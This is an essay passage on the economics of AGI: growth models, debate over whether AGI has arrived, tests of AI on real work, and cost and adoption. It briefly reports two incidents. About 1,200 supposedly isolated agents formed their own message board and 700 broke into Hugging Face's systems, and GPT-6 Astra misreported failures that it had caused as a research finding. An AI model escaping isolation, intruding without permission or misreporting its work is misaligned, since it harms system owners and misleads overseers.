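In practice the gain in output would fall somewhere between the two columns, since a translator can't become a plumber overnight. The elasticity matters even more. If it were 0.25, automating 80% of tasks would raise output only 1.7-fold with workers in place and 8.5-fold if they all moved. At 0.8, the gains would be 625-fold and 3,125-fold. Nobody can measure the elasticity in advance for an economy in which machines do most of the work, so the table is more useful for showing how bottlenecks affect output than for forecasting.

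In this model it makes no difference whether one general agent does the 80% or a collection of specialised services shares it. But the value of covering more tasks indirectly favours general AI, because a system that can learn any task is an obvious way to cover the last few.

### Acemoglu's small estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known case for modest effects in a paper that he circulated in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relied on Hulten's theorem, a rule for turning savings on individual tasks into a figure for the whole economy:

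productivity gain = share of tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu estimated that AI would be able to do only about 5% of tasks profitably within ten years, according to MIT Sloan. The post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* puts his estimated gain in total factor productivity at about 0.06% a year, or 0.6% over the decade. A 0.6% gain from 5% of tasks implies an average saving of about 12% on each affected task. He expected GDP to rise by closer to 1%, since firms also invest more when they become more productive.

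Other forecasts at the time were much larger. Goldman Sachs expected AI to raise world output by 7% over ten years, and McKinsey expected gains of $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year.

Most of the gap comes from the forecasters' different inputs. Any model in which AI does only 5% of tasks will give a modest answer. In the worked example, AI that did those tasks for free and without limit would raise output by only 5%, or 11% if the workers moved to other tasks. If AI saved 30% of the cost of 40% of tasks, Acemoglu's formula would give a gain of 12% over the decade, which is twenty times his estimate but still only about 1.1% a year.

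The 5% is also the part that has aged worst. Acemoglu took his inputs from existing studies of which tasks AI could help with and how much time it saved. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* gives simple writing, translation and classification as the obvious examples of what AI was automating. By the end of 2026, general models were proving famous theorems and directing other agents through long projects, so the estimate is no longer a good guide to how much AI will be able to do by 2034. It may be more accurate about how much work firms will actually give to AI, which depends on cost and adoption as well as ability.

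Hulten's theorem works well only for small changes, when the rest of the economy stays roughly as it was. It leaves out the effects of AI that designs new products or speeds up research, unless the economist adds them separately.

### When AI can do every task

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens in the long run if AI can do everything. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into any kind of useful work, and explicitly separates it from transformative AI. In his model, AGI means that every task can be done with a finite, though possibly very large, amount of computing power. He also assumes that the world's computing power keeps growing without limit.

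Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, so if it stayed fixed while the economy grew, its price would rise without limit. He suggests this may include producing food and energy, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work, such as arts and crafts or hospitality, is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it.

In this model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. If people kept an essential task to themselves, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else multiplied. Its price would rise until it was worth using computing power to do the task, however much that took. People therefore don't keep the essential tasks they do relatively well, as they would if they and AI specialised like trading countries.

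If all work is bottleneck work, output then follows a short equation:

output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace everyone's work, and A is the output per unit of computing power. After AGI, total output is the sum of what people and computers produce, whereas before AGI each needed the other. Suppose H is 1. When Q is also 1, output is 2A and workers earn half of it. When Q reaches 99, output is 100A and workers earn 1%. Output has risen 50-fold but wages haven't changed, because an employer will pay a worker only what the equivalent computing power would cost. As computing power keeps growing, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

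Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could do better by living in a zone without AGI and producing as they did before. This argument is weaker if AI and people compete for something scarce, such as land, and any particular worker could still earn less.

Wages could change abruptly on the way to that end point. In the worked example, the people doing the last 20% of tasks earn nearly all the income, because AI's work has become almost free and theirs is scarce. If AI then learned those tasks, output would jump but their pay would collapse to the price of computing power. Restrepo finds such sudden falls when a lack of new algorithms limits automation. When the algorithms already exist and a lack of computing power is the limit, wages move gradually.

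Restrepo's model also allows AGI without transformation, at least for a while. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers could together perform about 10²¹. If AGI needed as much computation as a brain, those computers could do the work of between 1,000 and 100,000 people. The estimate for the world's computers dates from 2023, and AI might need much less computation than a brain. Still, someone could discover how to build AGI before there were enough chips for it to transform the economy.

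AGI does not guarantee fast growth in this model either, because output grows at the same rate as computing power. If computing power grew by 3% a year, so would the economy. AGI that also does science raises the rate, by an amount that depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In one plausible case, output would grow 40% a year if computing power grew 30%. Restrepo finds no growth explosion unless computing power explodes, but he takes the growth of computing power as given. If AI built the chip factories and power stations, a richer economy could build more computers, which would make it richer still.

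### Taking AGI literally

In *Taking AGI Literally*, an April 2026 draft, the economist Tom Cunningham argues that many of his colleagues don't work out the full implications of AGI. He defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical work through robots. He says its economic effects would be "unprecedented in all of human history" if it arrived, but he doesn't claim that it will.

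Cunningham treats each AGI as an extra worker. He starts with 100 million of them, roughly the number of Nvidia H100-equivalent chips he expects to exist in 2030, and doubles the number every year. In a standard growth model, workers receive two-thirds of national income. Cunningham estimates that doubling the labour force each year would raise output by a third annually, before counting new machines and buildings. The usual formula gives 2 to the power of two-thirds, a rise of 59%, so his estimate is too low. Once capital catches up with labour, output roughly doubles each year until land, energy or minerals run short.

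The starting point is more generous. The United States has about 170 million workers, so even if all the AGIs were there, the total labour force would take several years to come close to doubling annually. An H100 also performs only about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a tenth of the lower estimate Restrepo cites for a brain. With annual doubling, however, even large errors of this kind cause fairly short delays. If AGI needed ten chips per worker, Cunningham's economy would be a little over three years behind his schedule, and if it needed a thousand, it would be ten years behind.

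He answers the most common objection, slow diffusion, in the same way. Suppose actual output closes only about 3.5% of the gap to potential output each year, so adoption takes 20 years to get halfway. After five years of doubling, potential output is 32 times its starting level. Closing 3.5% of the gap then adds more than the whole original economy, and soon actual output is doubling every year too.

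This reply works only if adoption speeds up as the gap widens, and Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting slow diffusion suggest it might not. A hospital that needs three years to test a new system may still need three years when the system is a hundred times better. Cunningham would presumably reply that a rival hospital or country wouldn't wait. He makes that argument about regulation, saying the rewards for getting round the rules would become incredibly strong.

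Bottlenecks are harder for him to dismiss. He cites a 2019 result by Aghion, Jones and Jones that growth can stay ordinary if AI takes over tasks one after another and each is a strong complement to the rest. But he argues that if some task still needs a person, the world doesn't yet have AGI. That is true under his definition. Under definitions that cover only mental work, such as Hendrycks's, AGI could exist while people still did all the building and nursing, and the limit on growth would apply.

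One bottleneck could remain even with literal AGI, because some people may want a human teacher or therapist even if they couldn't tell a human from an AI. Cunningham replies that this preference would affect who earns the income, while the output of everything else kept doubling. He adds that for 200 years people have swapped the local tailor and musician for factory clothes and recordings. His reply holds if people would be content with a fixed amount of human service, which would make it supplementary work in Restrepo's sense. If they wanted more of it as they grew richer, human service would remain a bottleneck and slow the growth in what they actually cared about.

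Cunningham suspects that many of his opponents mean something weaker by AGI. Tyler Cowen, one of the economists he names, partly confirms this. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July 2026 talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) accepted that AI will be very powerful but doubted that AGI is a well-defined concept, and described the change as "a continuum rather than a discrete point". On a continuum, AI that does 95% of tasks might arrive long before AI that does all of them, and Cunningham's argument applies only to the latter.

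### The cost of checking AI's work

People may also need to check what AI produces. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that growth will soon depend on how much of this work people can check. It compares the cost of having AI do a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of checking the result, which depends on human time and experience. The two costs divide work into four zones, depending on whether each is high or low.

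| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: short pieces of code with clear tests | Runaway risk zone: running a pension fund for thirty years |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone: restoring an old violin | Pure tacit zone: raising a child |

Their theory would explain why chat, images and short bursts of code caught on first, since users can judge them in seconds. Checking also limits productivity gains. If a report takes ten hours to write and one hour to check, AI that writes reports instantly can make its user at most ten times as productive.

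Firms could avoid this limit by not checking. Catalini and colleagues expect many to do so, because the firm keeps the savings while others bear much of the risk. This could produce what they call a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output grows fast but much of it isn't what people wanted. If they are right, fast GDP growth would be weaker evidence of transformation than it looks. They also expect human checking to get scarcer, because experts learn their trade by doing routine work when they are young, and AI is taking over that work.

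Machines could do the checking instead. This already works in mathematics, as the Lean proofs show, so the argument for a limit is weak there. Catalini and colleagues object that an AI checking another AI may share its blind spots and give false confidence. That worry is fair for a business plan or a diagnosis, where no program can test every step. Their limit therefore depends on how much of the economy's work comes to have an automated checker like Lean. It would apply even to an AGI that could do every task, because people would still have to decide whether to trust it.

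### Agents that have to work together

Cunningham names Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, among those who seem to think AGI might not change everything. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) set out the model behind their earlier claim that transformation depends on how well agents coordinate. They separate competence, or skill at particular tasks, from coordination, the ability to stay productive as a group grows.

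They illustrate competence with a small economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Each coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and each writer scores the reverse. Combining either pair of scores with the formula from the worked example gives 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each task, so its combined score is 5. An AI that scored 4 at both tasks would outscore every person in the economy but not the team. This is one way AI could exceed the average person on every test without displacing many firms.

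Coordination determines how large a firm can grow. Output per worker rises at first, as people divide up the work, and later falls, as they spend more time keeping each other informed. In the example, the most productive size depends on the group's average coordination score, c:

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1

The best firm size is 6 workers at a score of 0.75, about 16 at 0.9, and 174 at 0.99. Above 1 there is no best size, since every extra worker makes the others more productive. People can't reach that level because their attention is limited and their interests differ, but copies of one AI, which share the same knowledge, might be able to.

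Imas and colleagues then add AI to the economy and improve it in different ways. "Minimal AGI" at least matches the average person in both competence and coordination. "Supercompetent" AI beats everyone at every task but coordinates no better than before.

| AI in the economy | Pay of coders and writers | Pay of coordinators | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.15 | 2.41 | All 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 2.90 | 1.30 | All 14 |
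| Supercompetent AI | 0.39 | 0.48 | All 14 |

Pay falls by about 90% for the specialists, but nobody loses a job, and AI firms stay small, at about seven copies. A single giant AI firm takes over the largest markets only when coordination passes 1, and some coordinators then lose their jobs. This happens even if the AI's task skills are modest. Imas concluded that AI's impact "will likely show up in wages before market structure or employment".

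That order depends on what else the workers could do. In the economy above, a person who stays out of work gets the equivalent of 0.25, so nearly any wage is worth accepting. When Imas and colleagues raised this to 1 and then improved the AI's coordination, all twelve specialists kept their jobs until the coordination score reached about 0.85. They then lost their jobs at once, along with the extra pay they had been earning. In a country with generous benefits or plenty of other work, employment might move as soon as wages do. Early studies that Imas and colleagues cite don't clearly support the predicted order either, with junior employment in exposed occupations down 7.7–19% and starting wages down 4.2%.

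They can also say when an employer would stop hiring people altogether. With one type of worker, people keep their jobs as long as this holds:

(best ratio of human to AI productivity on any task) + (human lead in coordination × log(1 + firm size)) > (what people could get elsewhere ÷ cost of running one AI)

Suppose AI is twice as productive as people at everything, and people could get 0.6 of an AI's running cost elsewhere. The first term is 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so people leave if they have no lead in coordination. With a lead of 0.1 in a firm of 20, the second term adds about 0.3, bringing the total to about 0.8, and they stay. AI that closed the coordination gap would put them out of work, even if its scores on individual tasks hadn't changed.

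There is fairly good evidence that today's agents coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Toby Ord that output grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so 100 agents produce only 9 to 23 times as much as one. The estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, which suggests that the model mattered much more than the number of agents in results like the Navier–Stokes proof.

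Another of their examples is less convincing. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another set up their own message board, and 700 of them broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues rightly count this as a breakdown in alignment among agents, but the 700 agents acted together without permission, so the incident isn't clear evidence that agents coordinate badly.

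The model is also partly compatible with Cunningham's. Its firms can rent any number of AI copies at a fixed price, so production could grow enormously through thousands of seven-copy firms. Better coordination makes each copy more productive and changes how the market is divided among firms. With enough chips to run all those firms, an economy could therefore reach the large increase in output that Cunningham expects before AI coordinates any better than people do.

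### What each position has to assume

| Position | Assumption it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu: AI adds about 1% to GDP in ten years | AI can profitably do only about 5% of tasks | Firms handing a much larger share of their work to AI |
| Restrepo: output follows computing power, and labour's share falls to zero | AI can do every essential task at some finite cost, and computing power keeps growing | A lasting shortage of chips or energy |
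| Cunningham: growth becomes explosive | AI can do literally every task, and adoption speeds up as the gains grow | Adoption that keeps its usual pace however large the gains |
| Catalini and colleagues: checking limits growth | People have to check most of AI's work themselves | Reliable automatic checks outside mathematics and code |
| Imas and colleagues: transformation waits for coordination | Groups of AI agents become less efficient as they grow | Large groups that beat small ones on the same total computing power |

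Acemoglu and Cunningham could both be right, since Acemoglu forecasts one decade and Cunningham describes a world in which AI can do everything. The sharper disagreement is with people who expect AI to do nearly all work but growth to stay ordinary. In the worked example, leaving 1% of tasks to people caps output at 100 times today's level, even if no worker moves to those tasks. To expect ordinary growth with that much automation, someone has to believe either that the economy will take a very long time to approach the cap, or that tasks are much worse substitutes for one another than an elasticity of one half implies.

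## Claims that AGI has arrived and tests on real work

Economists treat the amount of work AI can do as an assumption in their models. That amount became a matter of public dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI's president suggested that the company's new model might be AGI. The same model failed about four times out of five on a test of real freelance projects.

### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman closed with the phrase quoted in the title. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted by Siegler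 (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

Brockman emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. It was much faster and modestly more reliable than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. The two men could both be right, but if Altman is, it matters little that Astra might qualify as AGI.

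Others had made similar claims about earlier models. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Tyler Cowen wrote that he thought it was AGI, and Ethan Mollick called it "jagged AGI", meaning that it was superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. Mollick used the same phrase in November 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a far more capable model, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The phrase is therefore not very informative about what either model can do.

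Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. Researchers without a stake in the launch were more doubtful. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, who expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but such failures only count against definitions that require AI to match every human ability, and the definition by Morris and colleagues covers only most cognitive tasks.

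Brockman had also pointed to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called the result meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argues that no definition or measure of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra by, so she doesn't believe it is AGI. Her conclusion doesn't seem to follow, since without a stable definition nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI either.

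### The clause in the Microsoft agreement

For several years, the term "AGI" had legal consequences. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology. natlikethat explains in *Why there is no AGI* that, under the original agreement, OpenAI's board could declare that it had achieved AGI and withdraw those rights. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration.

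The companies changed the agreement in late 2025 so that an independent panel would decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, and iClarified (2026) describes this version. On 27 February 2026 they said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same.

Two months later Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the condition. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI published the same terms.

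Neither list of terms mentions AGI, but Willison (2026), a software developer who had followed the AGI clause's wording, took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause was no longer in effect. Analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) agreed, and Brockman confirmed in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger.

Because of the removal, Brockman's remark is weaker evidence than a declaration under the old agreement would have been. Under that agreement, Microsoft would have had money at stake and a panel would have had to examine the claim. In September 2026, nobody had to accept or contest his claim.

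The clause also shows how hard it is to base a rule on AGI. Two companies with expensive lawyers and full access to the technology chose fixed dates instead. A government that wanted to impose duties on a developer "once AGI exists" would face the same problem with less access.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures whether a paying client would accept an AI's work, and does not use the word AGI. Its projects include 3D design, architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web apps. Scale AI, which built the index with the non-profit Center for AI Safety, reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. The Decoder reports that the index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total.

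An AI agent gets the same brief and files that the freelancer received. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

| Date | AI system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at the time | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
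| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort | 41.3% |

The mid-2026 figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic published the November figures when it released Fable 5.2. Many of the failures in 2025 were basic, such as corrupt or empty files, missing pieces and inconsistent material (Tech Brew, 2025). Some of the later improvement came from better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and check its files. The models themselves may therefore have improved less than their scores, though this makes no difference to anyone who just wants the work done.

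The rise from about 6 projects in 240 to about 99 took thirteen months. I would be reluctant to call 41% a plateau.

The automation rate gives every project equal weight, whatever its price. The average price is $600, three times the median, so a few expensive projects account for much of the money. An agent that completed only the cheapest half of the projects would score 50% but cover at most a sixth of their total value.

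### Epoch AI's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the list of requirements they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task to the model.

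The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) stress that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to automation.

One of Astra's mistakes shows why the missing part matters. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who read only the write-up could have believed that finding.

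By November, Epoch had tested newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the standard of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

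The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This supports Catalini and colleagues' worry about AI checking other AI, at least for research and design.

Epoch's test drops tasks that AI has mastered, so its average score can stay low even as Epoch steadily automates its work. For example, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

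### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has measured how often its agents complete research tasks its staff delegate to them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the period up to October, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Time the task would take a person | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
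|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the rise since March doesn't measure ability alone. If researchers delegated harder work as they came to trust the agents, the true improvement would be larger than the table shows.

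An agent's success rate doesn't measure the time it saves, because someone has to find out which attempts failed. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and she has to do all of it herself whenever the agent fails. The time saved then depends heavily on how long she takes to check the agent's work.

| Agent's success rate | Time saved if checking takes 20 minutes | Time saved if checking takes an hour |
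|---|---|---|
| 79% | 68% | 46% |
| 46% | 35% | 13% |
| 25% | 14% | None (8% more time) |

The assumption about failed attempts is too pessimistic. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. So a researcher can often rescue an attempt by correcting the agent, and figures for unaided agents understate how useful they are.

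In a survey, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to keep the best coding agents. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, while those at the 90th percentile used $23,000. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

### Whether current systems are AGI

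For the best systems of late 2026, the main definitions give every answer from "years ago" to "nowhere near".

| Definition of AGI | Do the best systems of late 2026 meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Generality at any level of skill | Yes, for several years | Language models can attempt an open-ended range of tasks |
| Expert performance on exam questions | Very probably | General models now prove theorems far harder than any exam question |
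| Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI" | Unsettled | They beat skilled adults at much mathematics and coding but fall short on open-ended work |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' well-educated adult | Probably not | It requires all ten abilities, and uneven systems lose marks on the weakest |
| OpenAI's charter | No | The best system matches professionals on 41% of a set of remote projects, and the charter asks it to outperform people at most valuable work |
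| AI that brings 10% growth in world GDP | No | The world economy is growing at an ordinary pace |

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who holds the view in the first row, argues in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) that the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate. This use of the word is coherent and probably closer to the original contrast with Deep Blue than most later definitions.

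Two pioneers of the field, Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, told Musser that today's systems don't qualify as AGI. Goertzel says that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. That is a high standard, since most people couldn't do everything Goertzel can. Bach objects that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet. He is judging how a system learns, so even an AI that could do every job might fail his test.

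The hardest level to judge is "Competent AGI", where the standard is the median skilled adult. Epoch's results suggest that AI hasn't reached it, but Epoch's employees may well be better than the median person who does such work. Nobody has tested AI across most cognitive tasks, so any confident answer is mostly a guess about the untested ones.

Among the definitions of AGI based on work, the one in OpenAI's charter is the one that AI most clearly fails to meet. That might soon become less clear if scores on the Remote Labor Index keep rising as they did in 2026, although the index leaves out nursing, construction and other physical work.

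### From test scores to the economy

The 41% figure covers only freelance projects that a person can deliver as files, so it is not an estimate of the share of all tasks that AI could take over in the economic model. With an elasticity of one half and workers staying in place, a 41% share would raise output 1.7-fold. If such projects were a third of all tasks, AI would be doing about 14% of the total, and output would rise by at most 16%. Nobody knows what fraction of all tasks they make up, and the test wasn't designed to measure it.

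Unlike most jobs, freelance projects come with a complete brief, which also makes them unusually easy to hand over. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* makes this point about GDPval, OpenAI's test of workplace tasks, which can't measure meetings or the slow work of earning a client's trust. OpenAI itself says that most jobs are more than a collection of written-down tasks. An AI could therefore pass a test of every task in an accountant's job description while the firm still needed the accountant.

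The scores can also understate AI's effect on work. The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for a near miss, so an AI's flawed animation adds nothing to the automation rate, even if a freelancer can fix it in two hours instead of spending eleven making her own. She would be several times more productive on that project, and she might cut her price, find more clients and work as many hours as before.

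Epoch thinks AI has had a slow economic impact because a person still has to find and fix each mistake in work below the required standard. On this view, better models should have little effect on a task until they meet its standard, and then the effect should come quickly. That speed is plausible for a research group that can change its methods in a week, but less so for a hospital or a bank. The automation rate also leaves out the cost of running the AI.

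## Cost, adoption and restriction in the record so far

An AI system could match people on every test and still change little because it costs too much, firms are slow to adopt it, or someone restricts its use. By late 2026, enough AI was in use to judge how much each of these obstacles mattered.

### What agents cost compared with people

In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. According to Fortune, the figure was just over $600 in mid-August. Emberson estimates for Epoch AI, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, that this use has recently doubled about every month. That growth can't continue for long, since after another year the median researcher would be using nearly $10 million of AI a day.

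Whether $2,400 a day is expensive depends on whose work the AI is helping with. Epoch AI estimates that AI researchers' pay ranges from about $50,000 a year for a postdoc to more than $30 million for a few stars. Comparing $2,400 with a researcher's daily pay (yearly pay divided by 250 working days) gives a rough idea of how much more that researcher would have to produce to cover the AI bill.

| Yearly pay | Pay per working day | Output needed to justify $2,400 of AI a day |
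|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $200 | 13 times as much |
| $300,000 | $1,200 | 3 times as much |
| $1 million | $4,000 | 1.6 times as much |
| $30 million | $120,000 | 1.02 times as much |

Spending this much could easily make sense for OpenAI's best-paid staff, but almost never for a university laboratory or an ordinary office. OpenAI also probably pays less than list price to run its own models. Most people need far less AI than a researcher who keeps several agents busy all day, so a firm that wants help with invoices could spend much less.

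Ordinary users can pay less for agents than the agents cost to run. The creator of OpenClaw, a tool for running agents, had a monthly bill of $1.3 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. At $150 an hour, that would pay about 50 full-time people. Yet OpenAI let OpenClaw's users run agents on a $23 monthly subscription, while Anthropic stopped its subscribers from doing the same because it couldn't sustain the computing costs. So some people may be using agents only because the AI developer covers part of the cost.

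METR (2026) defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget up to which the agent achieves more than people would with the same money. It tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour.

METR spent more than $10,000 on agent runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements and were better value than people on budgets of up to about $3,000, but people were better value on larger budgets. Agents seem to find the easier improvements cheaply and then run out of new things to try, so spending more on them doesn't help much.

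In most runs, the agents' experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost. METR thought a better set-up could make them much cheaper, but it expected little change in the expenditure horizon and doubted that the agents would produce a faster program. The study covers one task and models older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. It leaves out people and agents working together, which may be the best arrangement.

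### What falling prices change

AI is getting cheaper quickly. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. If prices fell at that rate, an AGI that cost $2,000 an hour would cost $25 after four years. If prices instead halved every two years, the same drop would take more than twelve years.

Cheaper computing doesn't remove the other costs of using an agent. Suppose a task takes a person three hours at $50 an hour, or $150. An agent costs $200 to run on the same task, and that cost falls by two-thirds each year. Someone spends half an hour checking the result, which costs $25, and does the whole task herself if the agent has failed.

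| | Agent's running cost | Average total cost if it succeeds half the time | Average total cost if it succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $200 | $300 | $240 |
| After one year | $67 | $167 | $107 |
| After two years | $22 | $122 | $62 |
| After three years | $7 | $107 | $47 |

The reliable agent becomes cheaper than the person after one year, and the unreliable one after two. After that, the agents' price hardly matters. Even if they were free, the total would be $40 with the reliable agent and $100 with the unreliable one, because people still have to check and redo work. So cost can delay the use of a capable AI by a few years, but a system that stays expensive for much longer probably fails too often.

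Prices might also fall more slowly than efficiency improves. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out that chips have become much cheaper for the work they do, but memory is in short supply. They also distinguish the cost of running a model from the cost of connecting it to a firm's own systems. The second cost is hard to observe, and cheaper chips don't reduce it.

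### How many people and firms use AI

Carollo and colleagues brought together data on data-centre projects, AI companies' revenue, prices and adoption, and reviewed other economists' research on jobs and productivity. They published the paper in November 2026 but finished most of the analysis in June.

According to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Federal Reserve paper, more than 40% of workers used AI at work by early 2026, but only about 10% used it every day. Firms tended to use it in a few departments, such as IT, marketing and finance, and relatively little in research and development, where it might do the most for long-run growth.

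Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share was about 18% at the end of 2025 in the Census Bureau's survey. Fortune reports that it was a quarter by December 2026, and above 60% among computing and publishing firms. But American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries in which 69% of businesses used AI.

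These figures can all be accurate, because the Census Bureau asks about the previous two weeks and most firms are small. For example, an economy might have 90 firms with ten employees each and 10 firms with a thousand each. If all the large firms and ten of the small ones used AI, only 20% of firms would use it, but 93% of employees would work for a firm that did. Neither percentage measures how much work the AI does.

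In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before.

OpenAI's own data suggest that most firms make much less serious use of AI than OpenAI does. One sign is the use of plugins, which give agents instructions for a job and access to company data. In OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, 9% of weekly users at typical firms used plugins, compared with 21% at leading firms and 95% inside OpenAI.

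Use outside OpenAI is deepening quickly, though. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people who weren't software developers. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Most of the researchers worked for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, and people who choose Codex are keener on agents than the average worker.

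### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Spending on data centres adds to demand whether or not the AI is useful. Firms that use AI may also produce more with the same workers, and only this second effect would bring a transformation.

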